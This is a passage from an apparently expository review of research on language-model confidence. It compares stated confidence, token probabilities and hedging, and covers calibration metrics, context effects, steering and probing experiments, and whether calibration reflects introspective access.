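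Many later papers omit details needed to replicate them. Kim and Kang collected 12 studies that compare stated confidence with a score based on probabilities, covering 15 methods in all. For four of the methods, the studies did not fully specify the text that preceded the answer when the researchers computed the score. Based on Kim and Kang's best reconstruction of those four, nine of the 15 methods used a prompt that did not ask for confidence and six used one that did.

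### Eighty models on one hard test

Tao and colleagues compared three of the scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, using 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters. One prompt asked for a short explanation, an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told the model to hedge its wording if it was unsure. The researchers took all three scores from the same reply, removing the stated number before the second model rated the hedging. The token confidence covered the generated reply, so it partly measured how predictable the explanation's wording was.

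Averaged over the 80 models, hedging words did best on both ECE and AUROC. These are four of the models:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, token | ECE, hedging | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token | AUROC, hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.166 | 0.748 | 0.684 | 0.748 |
| Grok 3 | 77.4% | 0.081 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.790 | 0.703 | 0.774 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9% | 0.361 | 0.366 | 0.334 | 0.599 | 0.539 | 0.755 |
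| Gemma 3 1B | 17.5% | 0.782 | 0.694 | 0.298 | 0.513 | 0.514 | 0.754 |

GPT-4.1's token confidence has less than half the ECE of its stated confidence, but its stated confidence ranks the answers better and would probably be more useful after recalibration. Across the whole set of models, the rank correlation between ECE and AUROC for hedging words was close to zero, so good calibration in a model's hedging doesn't indicate whether the hedging separates right answers from wrong ones.

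The small models' high AUROCs in the hedging column are misleading. In the Qwen3 family, the AUROC of hedging words fell from 0.763 for the smallest model, which answered 25% of questions correctly, to 0.705 for the model with 32 billion parameters, which answered 70% correctly. The AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.526 to 0.689 between the same two models. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty. The rater tended to give such replies low confidence, and many of them were wrong, so the hedging AUROC reflected failures to follow instructions that happened to coincide with wrong answers.

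This artifact also weakens the overall ranking, because many of the 80 models are small. For several of the strongest models, hedging words have no lead in AUROC. They tie with stated confidence for GPT-4.1 and trail it for Grok 3 and for DeepSeek's reasoning model (0.741 against 0.776). Missing data also makes the ranking less certain. Tao and colleagues dropped 17% of responses on average because their program couldn't find an answer or a confidence, and for the smallest Qwen3 model they dropped up to 5,000 of about 12,000.

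For the Qwen3 models, they also sampled ten more answers to each question and measured agreement, much as Xiong's team had. With the 32-billion-parameter model, agreement had an ECE of 0.082 and an AUROC of 0.817, compared with best figures of 0.149 and 0.705 from a single reply. Measuring agreement takes ten extra replies per question, and for the smallest models it ranked answers less well than hedging words did, though the artifact inflates the result for hedging words.

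### The same answers in different contexts

Kim and Kang's experiment resembles the worked example with Models A, B and C, because the answers and correctness labels stay fixed while the confidence scores change. They put questions from TriviaQA, SciQ (science), TruthfulQA and four subjects of MMLU to five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. This gave 20 combinations of model and question set, which they call settings, with 734 to 1,155 answers each. The model wrote its guess and its stated confidence in one reply. The researchers then computed the token confidence of that guess in three contexts, meaning three different texts placed before it:

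- the bare question followed by "Answer:";
- the same question, with "Answer:" moved to the start of the model's own reply;
- the original prompt, which asked for a guess and a probability.

These are the averages over the 20 settings:

| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token confidence, bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token confidence, "Answer:" in the reply | 0.297 | 0.549 |
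| Token confidence, original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Switching from the bare context to the original prompt changes the ECE gap between stated and token confidence by large amounts, but in opposite directions across settings, so the average seems unaffected. The gap had an average size of 0.304 in the bare context, and the switch changed it by an average of 0.287 in either direction. For AUROC, the gap was 0.145 and the change 0.189. The change comes entirely from token confidence, since the stated numbers stayed the same. For each metric, the type of confidence that scored better depended on the context in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only cases where the 95% intervals in both contexts ruled out a tie.

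ECE rose in some settings and fell in others because the context changed average token confidence, from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 under the original prompt. If 60 of 100 answers are right, as in the worked example, a score that averages 15% is 45 points too low and one that averages 73% is 13 points too high, so the original prompt looks better calibrated. If only 30 were right, the first score would be 15 points too low and the second 43 points too high, so the bare question would look better. Kim and Kang's results follow this pattern. Token confidence was better calibrated under the original prompt in eight of the ten settings with accuracy above 50%, and in none of the settings with accuracy below 50%.

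AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so the gain from 0.568 to 0.757 means that the context changed that ranking. Token confidence ranked the answers better under the original prompt in all 20 settings.

To find out which part of the prompt was responsible, Kim and Kang built it up in steps, with the answer always following "Guess:". The AUROC of token confidence was 0.611 with the question alone. It rose to 0.719 when they added an instruction to give only a short guess, and to 0.759 with the rest of the format. Adding the request for a probability barely changed it (0.757). The instruction to be brief also raised the average token confidence from 0.229 to 0.582. A plausible reason is surface form competition, in which different phrasings of the same answer split the probability between them. After a bare question, a model might begin with "The capital of Australia is",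 so a one-word answer gets a low probability even when it is right. An instruction to be brief removes most of the competing phrasings.

The other choices mattered less. Changing the ECE estimator moved the gap by at most 0.027 on average. A stricter rule for marking answers correct moved the gap by 0.181 in the bare context, but by only 0.005 under the original prompt. The shift between contexts was at least as large in four bigger models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The shift nearly vanished for four of the five main models when they answered multiple-choice questions with a letter, because a letter leaves little room for competing phrasings. Kim and Kang did not test closed models or models that reason before answering.

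They conclude that no context is neutral and that researchers should compute the score in the context where they will use it. If a system decides whether to deliver a model's own answer, it should compute token confidence under the prompt that produced the answer. Correction rules should also be fitted in the context where they will be applied. Fitting a rule in one context and applying it in the other raised the Brier score by between 0.05 and 0.15 on average, a large loss when properly fitted rules gave scores of 0.17 to 0.20.

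### Rewording the prompt and changing the answer

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, seem to have found the opposite. They gave 11 models ten wordings of the same instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and measured how much each confidence score changed when the answer kept its meaning. On science questions, the standard deviation across wordings averaged 0.06 for token confidence and 0.01 for stated confidence. But all ten wordings told the model to be concise, the instruction that made the most difference in Kim and Kang's experiment. The two results are compatible if small changes of wording are harmless but adding an instruction to be concise is not.

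A score can also be steady because it responds to nothing. Xia and colleagues therefore sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Their measure of sensitivity is how much more the confidence differs between the commonest answer and the rarest than among different phrasings of the commonest. These are averages over the models for SciQ and for PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects:

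| Score | SciQ: ECE | SciQ: AUROC | SciQ: sensitivity | PopQA: ECE | PopQA: AUROC | PopQA: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Stated confidence | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.07 |

Stated confidence hardly changed when the model gave a different answer to the same question, and it discriminated worst on both sets. P(True) is the most sensitive of the three measures, but it needs a second call to the model and access to token probabilities.

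A confidence score can do well on the usual metrics even if it has low sensitivity to the model's answer. Xia and colleagues simulated a score that always equals the true chance of a right answer to a question, regardless of which answer the model gave. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, because it separates easy questions from hard ones. On PopQA, a probe given only the question, and so with zero sensitivity, reached an AUROC of 0.82, well above that of stated confidence.

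Kim and Kang also found that stated confidence depends little on the answer. They wrote other answers into the model's reply and let the model add only the probability. On average, the reference answer got only 0.056 more confidence than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The two got the same number in 46% of these pairs, and the wrong answer got more in 22%. Wording mattered more, since on TriviaQA the standard form of a right answer got 0.114 more confidence than an equally correct alternative name. The models did react to absurd answers, such as the right answer to a different question, and gave those an average confidence of 0.183.

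Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) that chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the same answer appears in the user's message. With the answer presented as the model's own, the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU was 0.51 for a stated percentage and 0.23 for P(True), compared with 0.35 and 0.19 for the version without instruction tuning. In the Qwen3 family, by contrast, Tao and colleagues found that post-training improved both calibration and discrimination for all three of their scores. The effect of post-training evidently depends on the model and the test.

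### Easy tests, hard tests and current models

Most figures for commercial models concern stated confidence. Tao and colleagues, for instance, give no token confidence for Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's reasoning models. People who use such models through their developers' services often have to estimate confidence from a stated number, the wording of the answer or repeated sampling.

Whether a model looks overconfident depends heavily on how hard the test is. In a preregistered study of 11 models, Michael and colleagues found overconfidence on hard tests and underconfidence on easy ones, a pattern that psychologists described in people in 1977 as the hard-easy effect. Model A shows how this can arise if we treat its strong half as an easy test and its weak half as a hard one. It states 60% on both, but 96% of its answers are right on the easy test and 24% on the hard one, so it is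 underconfident by 36 points on the first and overconfident by 36 points on the second. Confidence that responds too little to difficulty is enough to produce the pattern, without any bias towards high or low numbers. Michael and colleagues favour an explanation of this sort for people as well.

Their age-at-death test, LifeEval, lets them measure the response directly, because they know the best achievable chance of success on each question. They regressed overconfidence on difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and a slope of 1 means that it doesn't fall at all. These are four of the models:

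| Model | Average chance of being right | Average stated confidence | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 0.996 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.604 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.327 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.092 |

The models' guesses were almost equally good, and close to the best possible average of 56.8%, so the large differences in ECE come from their stated confidence. Claude 3 Haiku stated about 80% confidence whether its guess had to be within one year or twenty. The five reasoning models had an average slope of 0.17, compared with 0.73 for the other six. LifeEval questions give the permitted margin of error, so it is easy to see how hard they are. Reasoning models might do less well when the question doesn't reveal its difficulty.

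More recent models state better confidence on *ConfidenceBench*. The Brier skill scores in the last column, calculated from accuracy and the Brier score, adjust for how many answers were right:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.44 |
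| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | −0.48 |

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but more of Gemini 3.1 Pro's score comes from its higher accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was no better than a constant equal to its accuracy, and Flash-Lite's was much worse than a constant. A human tester had the lowest ECE. With about 600 answers per model, noise alone could produce an ECE of roughly 0.04, so the best models may be better calibrated than their ECEs suggest.

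Results on mathematics are less encouraging. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) reports that, averaged over three sets of problems, GPT-5 mini's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.638 and an ECE of 0.181, Claude Haiku 4.5's had 0.584 and 0.300, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's had 0.686 and 0.136. Each model's Brier score is within 0.01 of its ECE. That would happen if a model stated close to 100% for nearly every answer, since both measures would then roughly equal the error rate.

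Changing the prompt can improve stated confidence. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT, Claude and Gemini models judged whether texts were faithful to their sources. The paper's own prompts for stating confidence improved calibration for every model, older and newer, and spread the stated confidences over a wider range.

The newest models can still be far too sure. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited AI agents that answer questions, and asked each model for a confidence from 0 to 100. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels than GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave almost all of its answers 90 or above. In the standard condition, Sol gave 123 answers at least 90% confidence. Its average confidence in them was 98.5%, and 83% were right. In the buried-evidence condition, Sol gave only five answers less than 90%, and one of those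 was right. Its average confidence in the other 118 was 98.4%, and 22 of them were wrong.

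## Does a stated confidence report how likely the answer is to be right?

A stated confidence usually carries some information about whether the answer is right, but it may follow two other things more closely. One is the model's internal uncertainty, shown, for example, by how often it would give the same answer if asked again. Researchers call a stated confidence faithful if it matches this uncertainty. The other is how readily the model stands by the answer when it could withhold it.

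Model B's stated confidence could match one of the three without matching the others. Its 90% on the weak half is far too high as an estimate of correctness, because only 24% of those answers are right. The same number would be faithful if Model B, when asked again, gave the same mostly wrong answers nine times out of ten. If Model B could also reply "I don't know", and it delivered every answer it had rated at 99% but withheld every one at 90%, its numbers would perfectly predict its decisions. Researchers can't tell from correctness labels alone which of the three a number tracks, so they also look at the model's later behaviour and at its activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer.

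### A state that forms just after the answer

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, asked when a model works out its confidence. The model might go back over the question and answer only when someone asks for a rating, or it might evaluate the answer automatically as soon as the answer is complete, store the result, and retrieve it later.

Most of the experiments used trivia questions and Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The prompt contained a question, Gemma's earlier answer and a line break, followed by a request to rate the answer with one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, after which Gemma wrote its rating. The activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so any confidence signal at the line break could not have depended on the request.

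The first experiment used steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations to see what changes. The researchers averaged the activations for the 25 answers with the highest ratings and for the 25 with the lowest, then subtracted one average from the other. All 50 answers were right, so the difference reflects the rating and not correctness. Adding this pattern at the line break raised Gemma's ratings of other answers, and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the final colon, steering worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break.

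In the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the tokens of a highly rated answer with an average over other answers. Gemma could no longer evaluate its answer, and its rating fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations, one token and layer at a time. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, and restoring the next token recovered none. Restoring the final colon at a late layer recovered nearly all of it, as expected, because the model computes the rating directly from that token.

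The activation at the line break might still hold details of the answer rather than a confidence signal. To check, the researchers took this activation from a question with a low-rated answer and inserted it while Gemma was rating a high-rated one. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged. The opposite swap raised the rating. Both shifts were larger than the change caused by swapping activations between two answers with similar ratings.

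The last experiment traced the route of the confidence information by blocking attention, the mechanism through which one token draws on earlier ones. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control block did, so Gemma was not computing its confidence from scratch at that point. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings when the prompt was very short. With the longer prompt it had no effect beyond the control, probably because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens in between. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20% of the ratings, at earlier layers.

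These results are good evidence that storage and retrieval happen, but weaker evidence of how much the rating depends on them, because the effects at the line break are partial. Kumaran and colleagues call storage the dominant route but not the only one. Most of the pattern reappeared with a numerical scale, with mathematics problems and in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. On the multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU, however, the swap produced only a statistically non-significant trend. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, overwriting the line break had no effect beyond the control, perhaps because the reasoning before the answer contained much of the same information.

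It is also uncertain whether the evaluation is automatic, because the prompt may have invited it. The prompt began by telling Gemma that it would see a question and an answer it had given before. Ordinary conversations do not begin this way, and the study did not test other wordings of the prompt.

### More than token probability

In Gemma, stated confidence appears to reflect more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Kumaran and colleagues summarised those probabilities in six ways, including the average, the lowest and the value for the first token. Together, the six summaries explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Interventions at the last token before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first word, left the ratings unchanged.

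They conclude that the rating reflects a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. This resembles what psychologists call a second-order account of confidence, in which people judge a decision using information beyond the evidence that produced it. In a first-order account, confidence is based on the same evidence as the decision.

The comparison between 10% and 38% gives the activations an advantage, because it sets six numbers against thousands, and the model later computes its rating from those thousands. The extra 38% may also reflect things other than quality, such as how familiar the topic is or how the answer is worded, which affected stated confidence in Kim and Kang's experiment. The experiments show where the rating comes from, but not what the stored state measures.

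### Predicting which answers a model will withhold

Dharshan Kumaran, that study's first author, examined this question in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. In the first phase of the experiment, a model answers a question and then rates its answer in a separate call, either with the ten phrases or from 0 to 100. In the second phase, another call shows the model the question and its answer and has it choose between giving a user that answer and abstaining with "I don't know". The model rates its answer without any information about the second phase.

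For comparison, Kumaran used the token confidence of the chosen option, after temperature scaling on separate questions. Four models that answered without reasoning first (Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen 3) took two multiple-choice tests, which gives eight settings. In each setting he computed two AUROCs for each score, one for separating right answers from wrong ones and one for separating delivered answers from withheld ones. The gap is the second minus the first:

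| Score | Median gap | Settings with a gap above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating with ten phrases | +0.13 | 7 of 8 |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | +0.20 | 6 of 7 |
| Token confidence | +0.02 | 2 of 8 |

The numerical ratings cover only seven settings because Gemma 4 gave a rating of 100 more than 98% of the time on one of the tests. Stated confidence predicted what the model would do better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while token confidence predicted both about equally well. The models still withheld wrong answers more often than right ones in all eight settings. Four reasoning models showed a similar gap for stated confidence, and the median gap was +0.16 over 16 settings.

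The usual prompt for the second phase urged caution, with the sentence "It's better to be safe than sorry." When Kumaran removed this warning, GPT-4o withheld 35% of its answers on SimpleQA instead of 72%, but the gaps remained much the same. Only the second phase changed, so the same confidence ratings went with very different rates of abstention. Stated confidence can therefore, at most, rank answers by how ready the model is to deliver them. It can't give the probability that the model will deliver a given answer, because that depends on the instructions.

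### Could the gap come from a threshold?

A positive gap doesn't show that stated confidence tracks something other than correctness. Suppose Model C is perfectly calibrated, delivers every answer it rates above 50%, and withholds the rest. Its confidence separates delivered answers from withheld ones with an AUROC of 1, and right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.875. The gap is 0.125, close to the median for the ten-phrase ratings, even though Model C bases its decisions only on its estimate of correctness. The gap arises because the model's confidence fully determines its decision, whereas correctness also depends on facts the model doesn't have.

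Kumaran recognises this problem and sets out to distinguish two accounts. In both, the model abstains when its stated confidence falls below a threshold. In the first, stated confidence is a signal of correctness plus noise. The second adds a separate component, readiness to commit, which is unrelated to correctness.

To distinguish the two accounts, Kumaran uses token confidence as a stand-in for the signal of correctness. He fits a straight line that predicts stated confidence from token confidence and keeps the residual, the part the line does not explain. He reasons that on the first account the residual is only noise and should predict neither abstention nor correctness, while on the second it should predict abstention but not correctness. Across the eight settings, the residual of the ten-phrase ratings had a median AUROC of 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness. When he did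 the reverse, predicting token confidence from stated confidence, the residual predicted both abstention (0.63) and correctness (0.69). Kumaran takes this as support for the second account.

The test doesn't separate the accounts as he defines them. On both, the model abstains when its stated confidence is low, and stated confidence includes the noise. Noise that happens to lower the confidence in an answer therefore also makes the model more likely to withhold it, so the residual should predict abstention on the first account too. The size of this effect is easy to work out if the signal and the noise follow normal distributions and the model withholds half of its answers. If noise makes up a share s of the variance in stated confidence, the residual's AUROC for abstention is

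0.5 + (2/π) × arcsin √(s/2).

With s = 0.1 this is 0.64, and the AUROC for correctness is 0.5. A model whose confidence is an estimate of correctness with 10% noise would produce nearly the same medians as Kumaran found. The two accounts are mathematically the same, since each adds a term unrelated to correctness, and they differ only in the name given to that term.

The residual can't be only random error in giving a rating, because the later decision, made in a separate call, would not share that error. Something stable must affect both. It could equally be a readiness to commit or a systematic mistake about correctness. For example, a model that overrates answers containing familiar names would state more confidence in them and also deliver them more often. Most of the effect remained when Kumaran controlled for the correctness label and, on SimpleQA, for question difficulty, but those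 controls can't remove mistakes of this kind.

The rating and the decision may also agree partly because they come from similar contexts, given the effect of context that Kim and Kang found. Both come from calls that show the model its earlier answer, while token confidence comes from the call that produced the answer.

A better test would increase the penalty for a wrong answer, which should make a model less willing to commit to an answer but leave its estimate of correctness unchanged. The penalty experiment by Wang, Zhou and colleagues is inconclusive because several of the models didn't change their decisions either.

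### How the two studies fit together

Kumaran also looked at activations at the position just after the answer, where the earlier study had found the stored state. In Gemma 4, he trained one probe to predict from these activations whether the answer was right and another to predict whether the model would later withhold it. The correctness probe reached an AUROC of 0.66 and the withholding probe reached 0.94, although the text up to that position had not mentioned abstaining. Gemma 3 gave similar results.

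He then steered Gemma 4's activations to change its decisions. He computed one pattern of activations for high stated confidence and one for high token confidence, and removed from the first whatever it shared with the second. Steering along the remaining pattern towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, while steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect. Steering with the part specific to token confidence also changed decisions, so stated confidence is not the only signal that affects them.

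Some of the difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is to be expected, because a model's activations must contain much of what determines its own decision to abstain, whereas correctness depends on the world. These experiments also used Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, where abstention was less related to correctness than in any of the other seven settings. The model withheld 16.9% of its wrong answers and 14.1% of its right ones.

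A single state that forms after the answer and feeds both the rating and the later decision would explain the results of both studies. One study describes this state as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question and the other as readiness to commit, but the interventions alone don't establish either description. The second study also shows that "richer" does not mean "more accurate". Stated confidence did contain something that token probability misses, but when Kumaran combined all three scores to predict correctness, the stated ratings added little to token confidence, a median of about 2% of the variation explained.

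How well stated confidence predicts correctness also depends on the questions. Gemma 3's ratings had an AUROC for correctness of 0.71 on open trivia in the first study and 0.56 in the second, which used SimpleQA questions converted to four-option multiple choice. The contrast between stated and token confidence is less clear in reasoning models. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token confidence in four of the seven settings where Kumaran could compare them. He treats token confidence as only a partial guide in these models because they have often settled on an answer before writing the final token.

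Both studies come from Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma, and they share a first author. The first study's interventions covered three models, and the second's covered only Gemma 4. Three of the second study's four tests are multiple choice, which makes token confidence simple to compute but leaves out most of what people ask models. In free text, a model can hedge, give part of an answer, or say that it doesn't know without being offered the option, so the gap might be different.

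### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They argue that the models contain good information about their own accuracy but do not use it when they state a confidence.

They first asked a model only to answer questions and trained a probe to predict how often the model got each one right in 50 attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the actual rate. A second probe, trained on prompts that asked only for a confidence, not an answer, predicted the number the model would state. Each probe reads one direction in the model's activations. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity between the two probes' directions stayed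 below 0.04 at every layer. Kumaran's two probes in Gemma 4, for correctness and for the decision, had a similarity of −0.01.

Directions at right angles don't prove that two signals are unrelated. If a model stored the same estimate in two places and each probe read a different one, the directions would have a similarity of 0, but the outputs would agree perfectly. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. Miao and Ungar's figures vary with the method. When they defined the directions by subtracting average activations, as in steering, the similarity was +0.26 at layer 21 for prompts that asked only for confidence.

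With the same method, the similarity became negative, falling as low as −0.63, when the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in one reply. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". It may matter because many evaluations ask for both together. They recommend asking for the confidence separately.

Their accuracy probe reads the model at the end of the prompt, before the model has written an answer, so it estimates how often the model gets such a question right and can't judge the answer that the model then gives. An outside observer might also have this information about the question's difficulty. Kumaran and colleagues, by contrast, found the state behind the rating only after the answer was complete, so the two studies may not be measuring the same thing.

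Steering along the confidence direction changed the confidence that models stated. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the average stated confidence was 49% without steering, 19% with strong negative steering and 88% with strong positive steering. Patterns derived only from mathematics problems also worked on other subjects. The sizes of the effects are uncertain, because a second set of results gives the average without steering as 19%, not 49%, for the same model and test. Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe's estimate to decide how far to steer each stated confidence, and report that this improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Like the rules for recalibration, the method needs labelled answers, but it can use information that is missing from the stated number.

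### Measuring faithfulness

To measure faithfulness, a researcher needs a number for the model's internal uncertainty, and there is no agreed way to get one. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared three. They studied how models word their reasoning and did not ask for a stated number. A second model rated how decisive each step sounded from 0 to 1, and the faithfulness of the step is

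F = 1 − |D − C|,

where D is the decisiveness of the wording and C is the internal confidence. A step that sounds 75% sure when the internal confidence is 90% scores 0.85. Correctness plays no part in the formula.

One estimate of C combines token probabilities with the model's hidden states (its activations) and carries confidence over from earlier steps. Another uses only the probabilities of the most likely tokens. For the third, the researchers let the model continue ten times from the same point and counted the continuations that were consistent with the original step. These are the averages for two reasoning models on AIME, a mathematics competition, and HLE, a very hard test across many subjects:

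| Model and test | Accuracy | Decisiveness of wording | Internal: hidden states | Internal: token probabilities | Internal: repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, AIME | 62.8% | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, HLE | 6.3% | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B, HLE | 11.2% | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

A model's accuracy can change greatly while its faithfulness barely changes. DeepSeek-R1 was a tenth as accurate on HLE as on AIME, but its faithfulness scores were almost the same, at 0.65 to 0.79 on both tests depending on the estimate. On AIME, the model's wording was too decisive according to the hidden-state and sampling estimates, but not decisive enough according to the token estimate.

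Gani and colleagues tested seven models on five tests and concluded that reasoning models do poorly at stating their internal confidence faithfully, and that training a model to reason does not fix this alone. Prompts that help ordinary models largely failed to help reasoning models. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) had reported improvements of up to 61% from prompts inspired by human metacognition.

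The scores are hard to interpret. Gani and colleagues average them evenly over the model's range of internal confidence (C). If a model worded everything with the same decisiveness (D), in the middle of that range, the average distance between D and C would be a quarter of the range's width. Its score would be at least 0.75, though it could be lower if internal confidence varied between the steps of one answer. The averages for DeepSeek-R1 8B and QwQ-32B are between 0.66 and 0.78, so a score in the 0.70s is not evidence that the wording follows the model's uncertainty. The formula also treats D and C as if they were on the same scale, but the researchers put the token estimate on a scale from 0 to 1 by dividing it by 8 and cutting off anything outside the range. A different divisor would change the faithfulness score of the same text.

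## Can a model be well calibrated with no access to its own state?

A model can be well calibrated with no access to its own state, because calibration depends only on how often the answers at each confidence level are right. The model can state its usual accuracy on similar questions, or repeat a number that a developer calculated from labelled answers. People also learn some facts about themselves from outside sources, such as their blood group from a medical record.

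### Four routes that need no self-inspection

The simplest way for a model to be well calibrated without access to its own state is to report its average accuracy every time, as Model A does. A one-line program could do the same, but any measure of discrimination would show that this confidence doesn't separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

A lookup table can do well on both calibration and discrimination. Suppose again that Model C's strong half is all geography and its weak half all tax law. A developer makes a table of how often the model has been right on each subject, 96% for geography and 24% for tax. Looking up each question's subject then gives exactly the confidence that Model C states, without using the model's activations or even its answers. If the model got 10 of 25 income tax questions right and 2 of 25 sales tax questions right, a more detailed table with three lines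 (96%, 40% and 8%) raises AUROC from 0.875 to 0.917 and lowers the Brier score from 0.110 to 0.098.

A model's weights could store its typical accuracy in each subject if its training showed which subjects it tends to get wrong. This would help a lot on some question sets. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, found that Llama 3 8B's results on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, depended strongly on the subject area. In many areas the model was nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

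Cues in a question can show how hard it is, even to a reader who knows nothing about the model's record. A question about an obscure village is probably harder than one about a capital city. Seo and colleagues point out that format matters too, because a guess at a two-option question is right at least half the time and a guess at an open question almost never. Once the model has answered, anyone who reads the reply can also use its wording. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict whether another model's answers were right, and the predictions were more accurate when the predictor saw the whole reply and not just the chosen letter.

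The last route is recalibration, which can turn Model B into Model C without using the model's internal state. Xiao and colleagues trained predictors on exam questions from MMLU, and one of them had an ECE of 0.105 on trivia questions. A correction fitted on 5% of the trivia labels cut this to 0.031 and left AUROC at 0.896. Training a model to state calibrated confidence can build a similar correction into its weights.

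A model that knows its own record knows something about itself, but an outsider with the same record knows it too. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that truthfully reports being bad at three-digit multiplication. If its training included many corrections of its multiplication, another model could draw the same conclusion from them, so the report is not evidence of introspection.

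The difference matters once the model changes. Suppose an update cuts Model C's accuracy on geography from 96% to 70%. The table would still give 96% until someone collected new labels. A model that based its confidence on a signal of how firmly it had recalled each fact might lower that confidence immediately.

### An internal signal with the wrong numbers

Model B's confidence, by contrast, depends on its own state, but the model is still badly miscalibrated. Suppose its internal signal is strong on half the questions and weak on the other half, and it states 99% confidence when the signal is strong and 90% when it is weak. Its confidence follows the signal, but the percentages don't match how often it is right.

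| | Confidence depends on an internal signal | Confidence comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | Model C, if it reads how firmly it recalled each fact | Model A, or Model C if it uses a table of subjects |
| Not calibrated | Model B, if it reads the same signal on a bad scale | A model that always states 95% and is right 60% of the time |

Model C has the same 100 answers and the same 100 numbers in both columns, so any score computed from those numbers is the same for both versions.

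The signal may also be a poor guide to the truth. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Chi and colleagues, which found that when a model answers falsely because it recalled a wrong association, its internal states look just like those behind a right answer. A model that had firmly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia would then recall "Sydney" with a strong signal, and perfect access to that signal would only make it state its mistake with high confidence.

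### What would show access?

Calibration can't provide evidence that a model has access to its own state, but two tests can. The outsider test checks whether the model's stated confidence predicts its correctness better than a comparable outside predictor does. The intervention test checks whether the stated confidence changes when someone changes the internal state it is supposed to report.

Model C shows how the outsider test works. If the strong half is all geography, an outsider with the two-line table matches Model C's AUROC of 0.875, so the test gives no evidence that Model C has access to its own state. If both halves contain the same mixture of subjects, the table gives 60% for every question and an AUROC of 0.5, so Model C must have information that isn't in the table. A better-informed outsider might still have that information, for example by noticing which questions mention obscure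 people.

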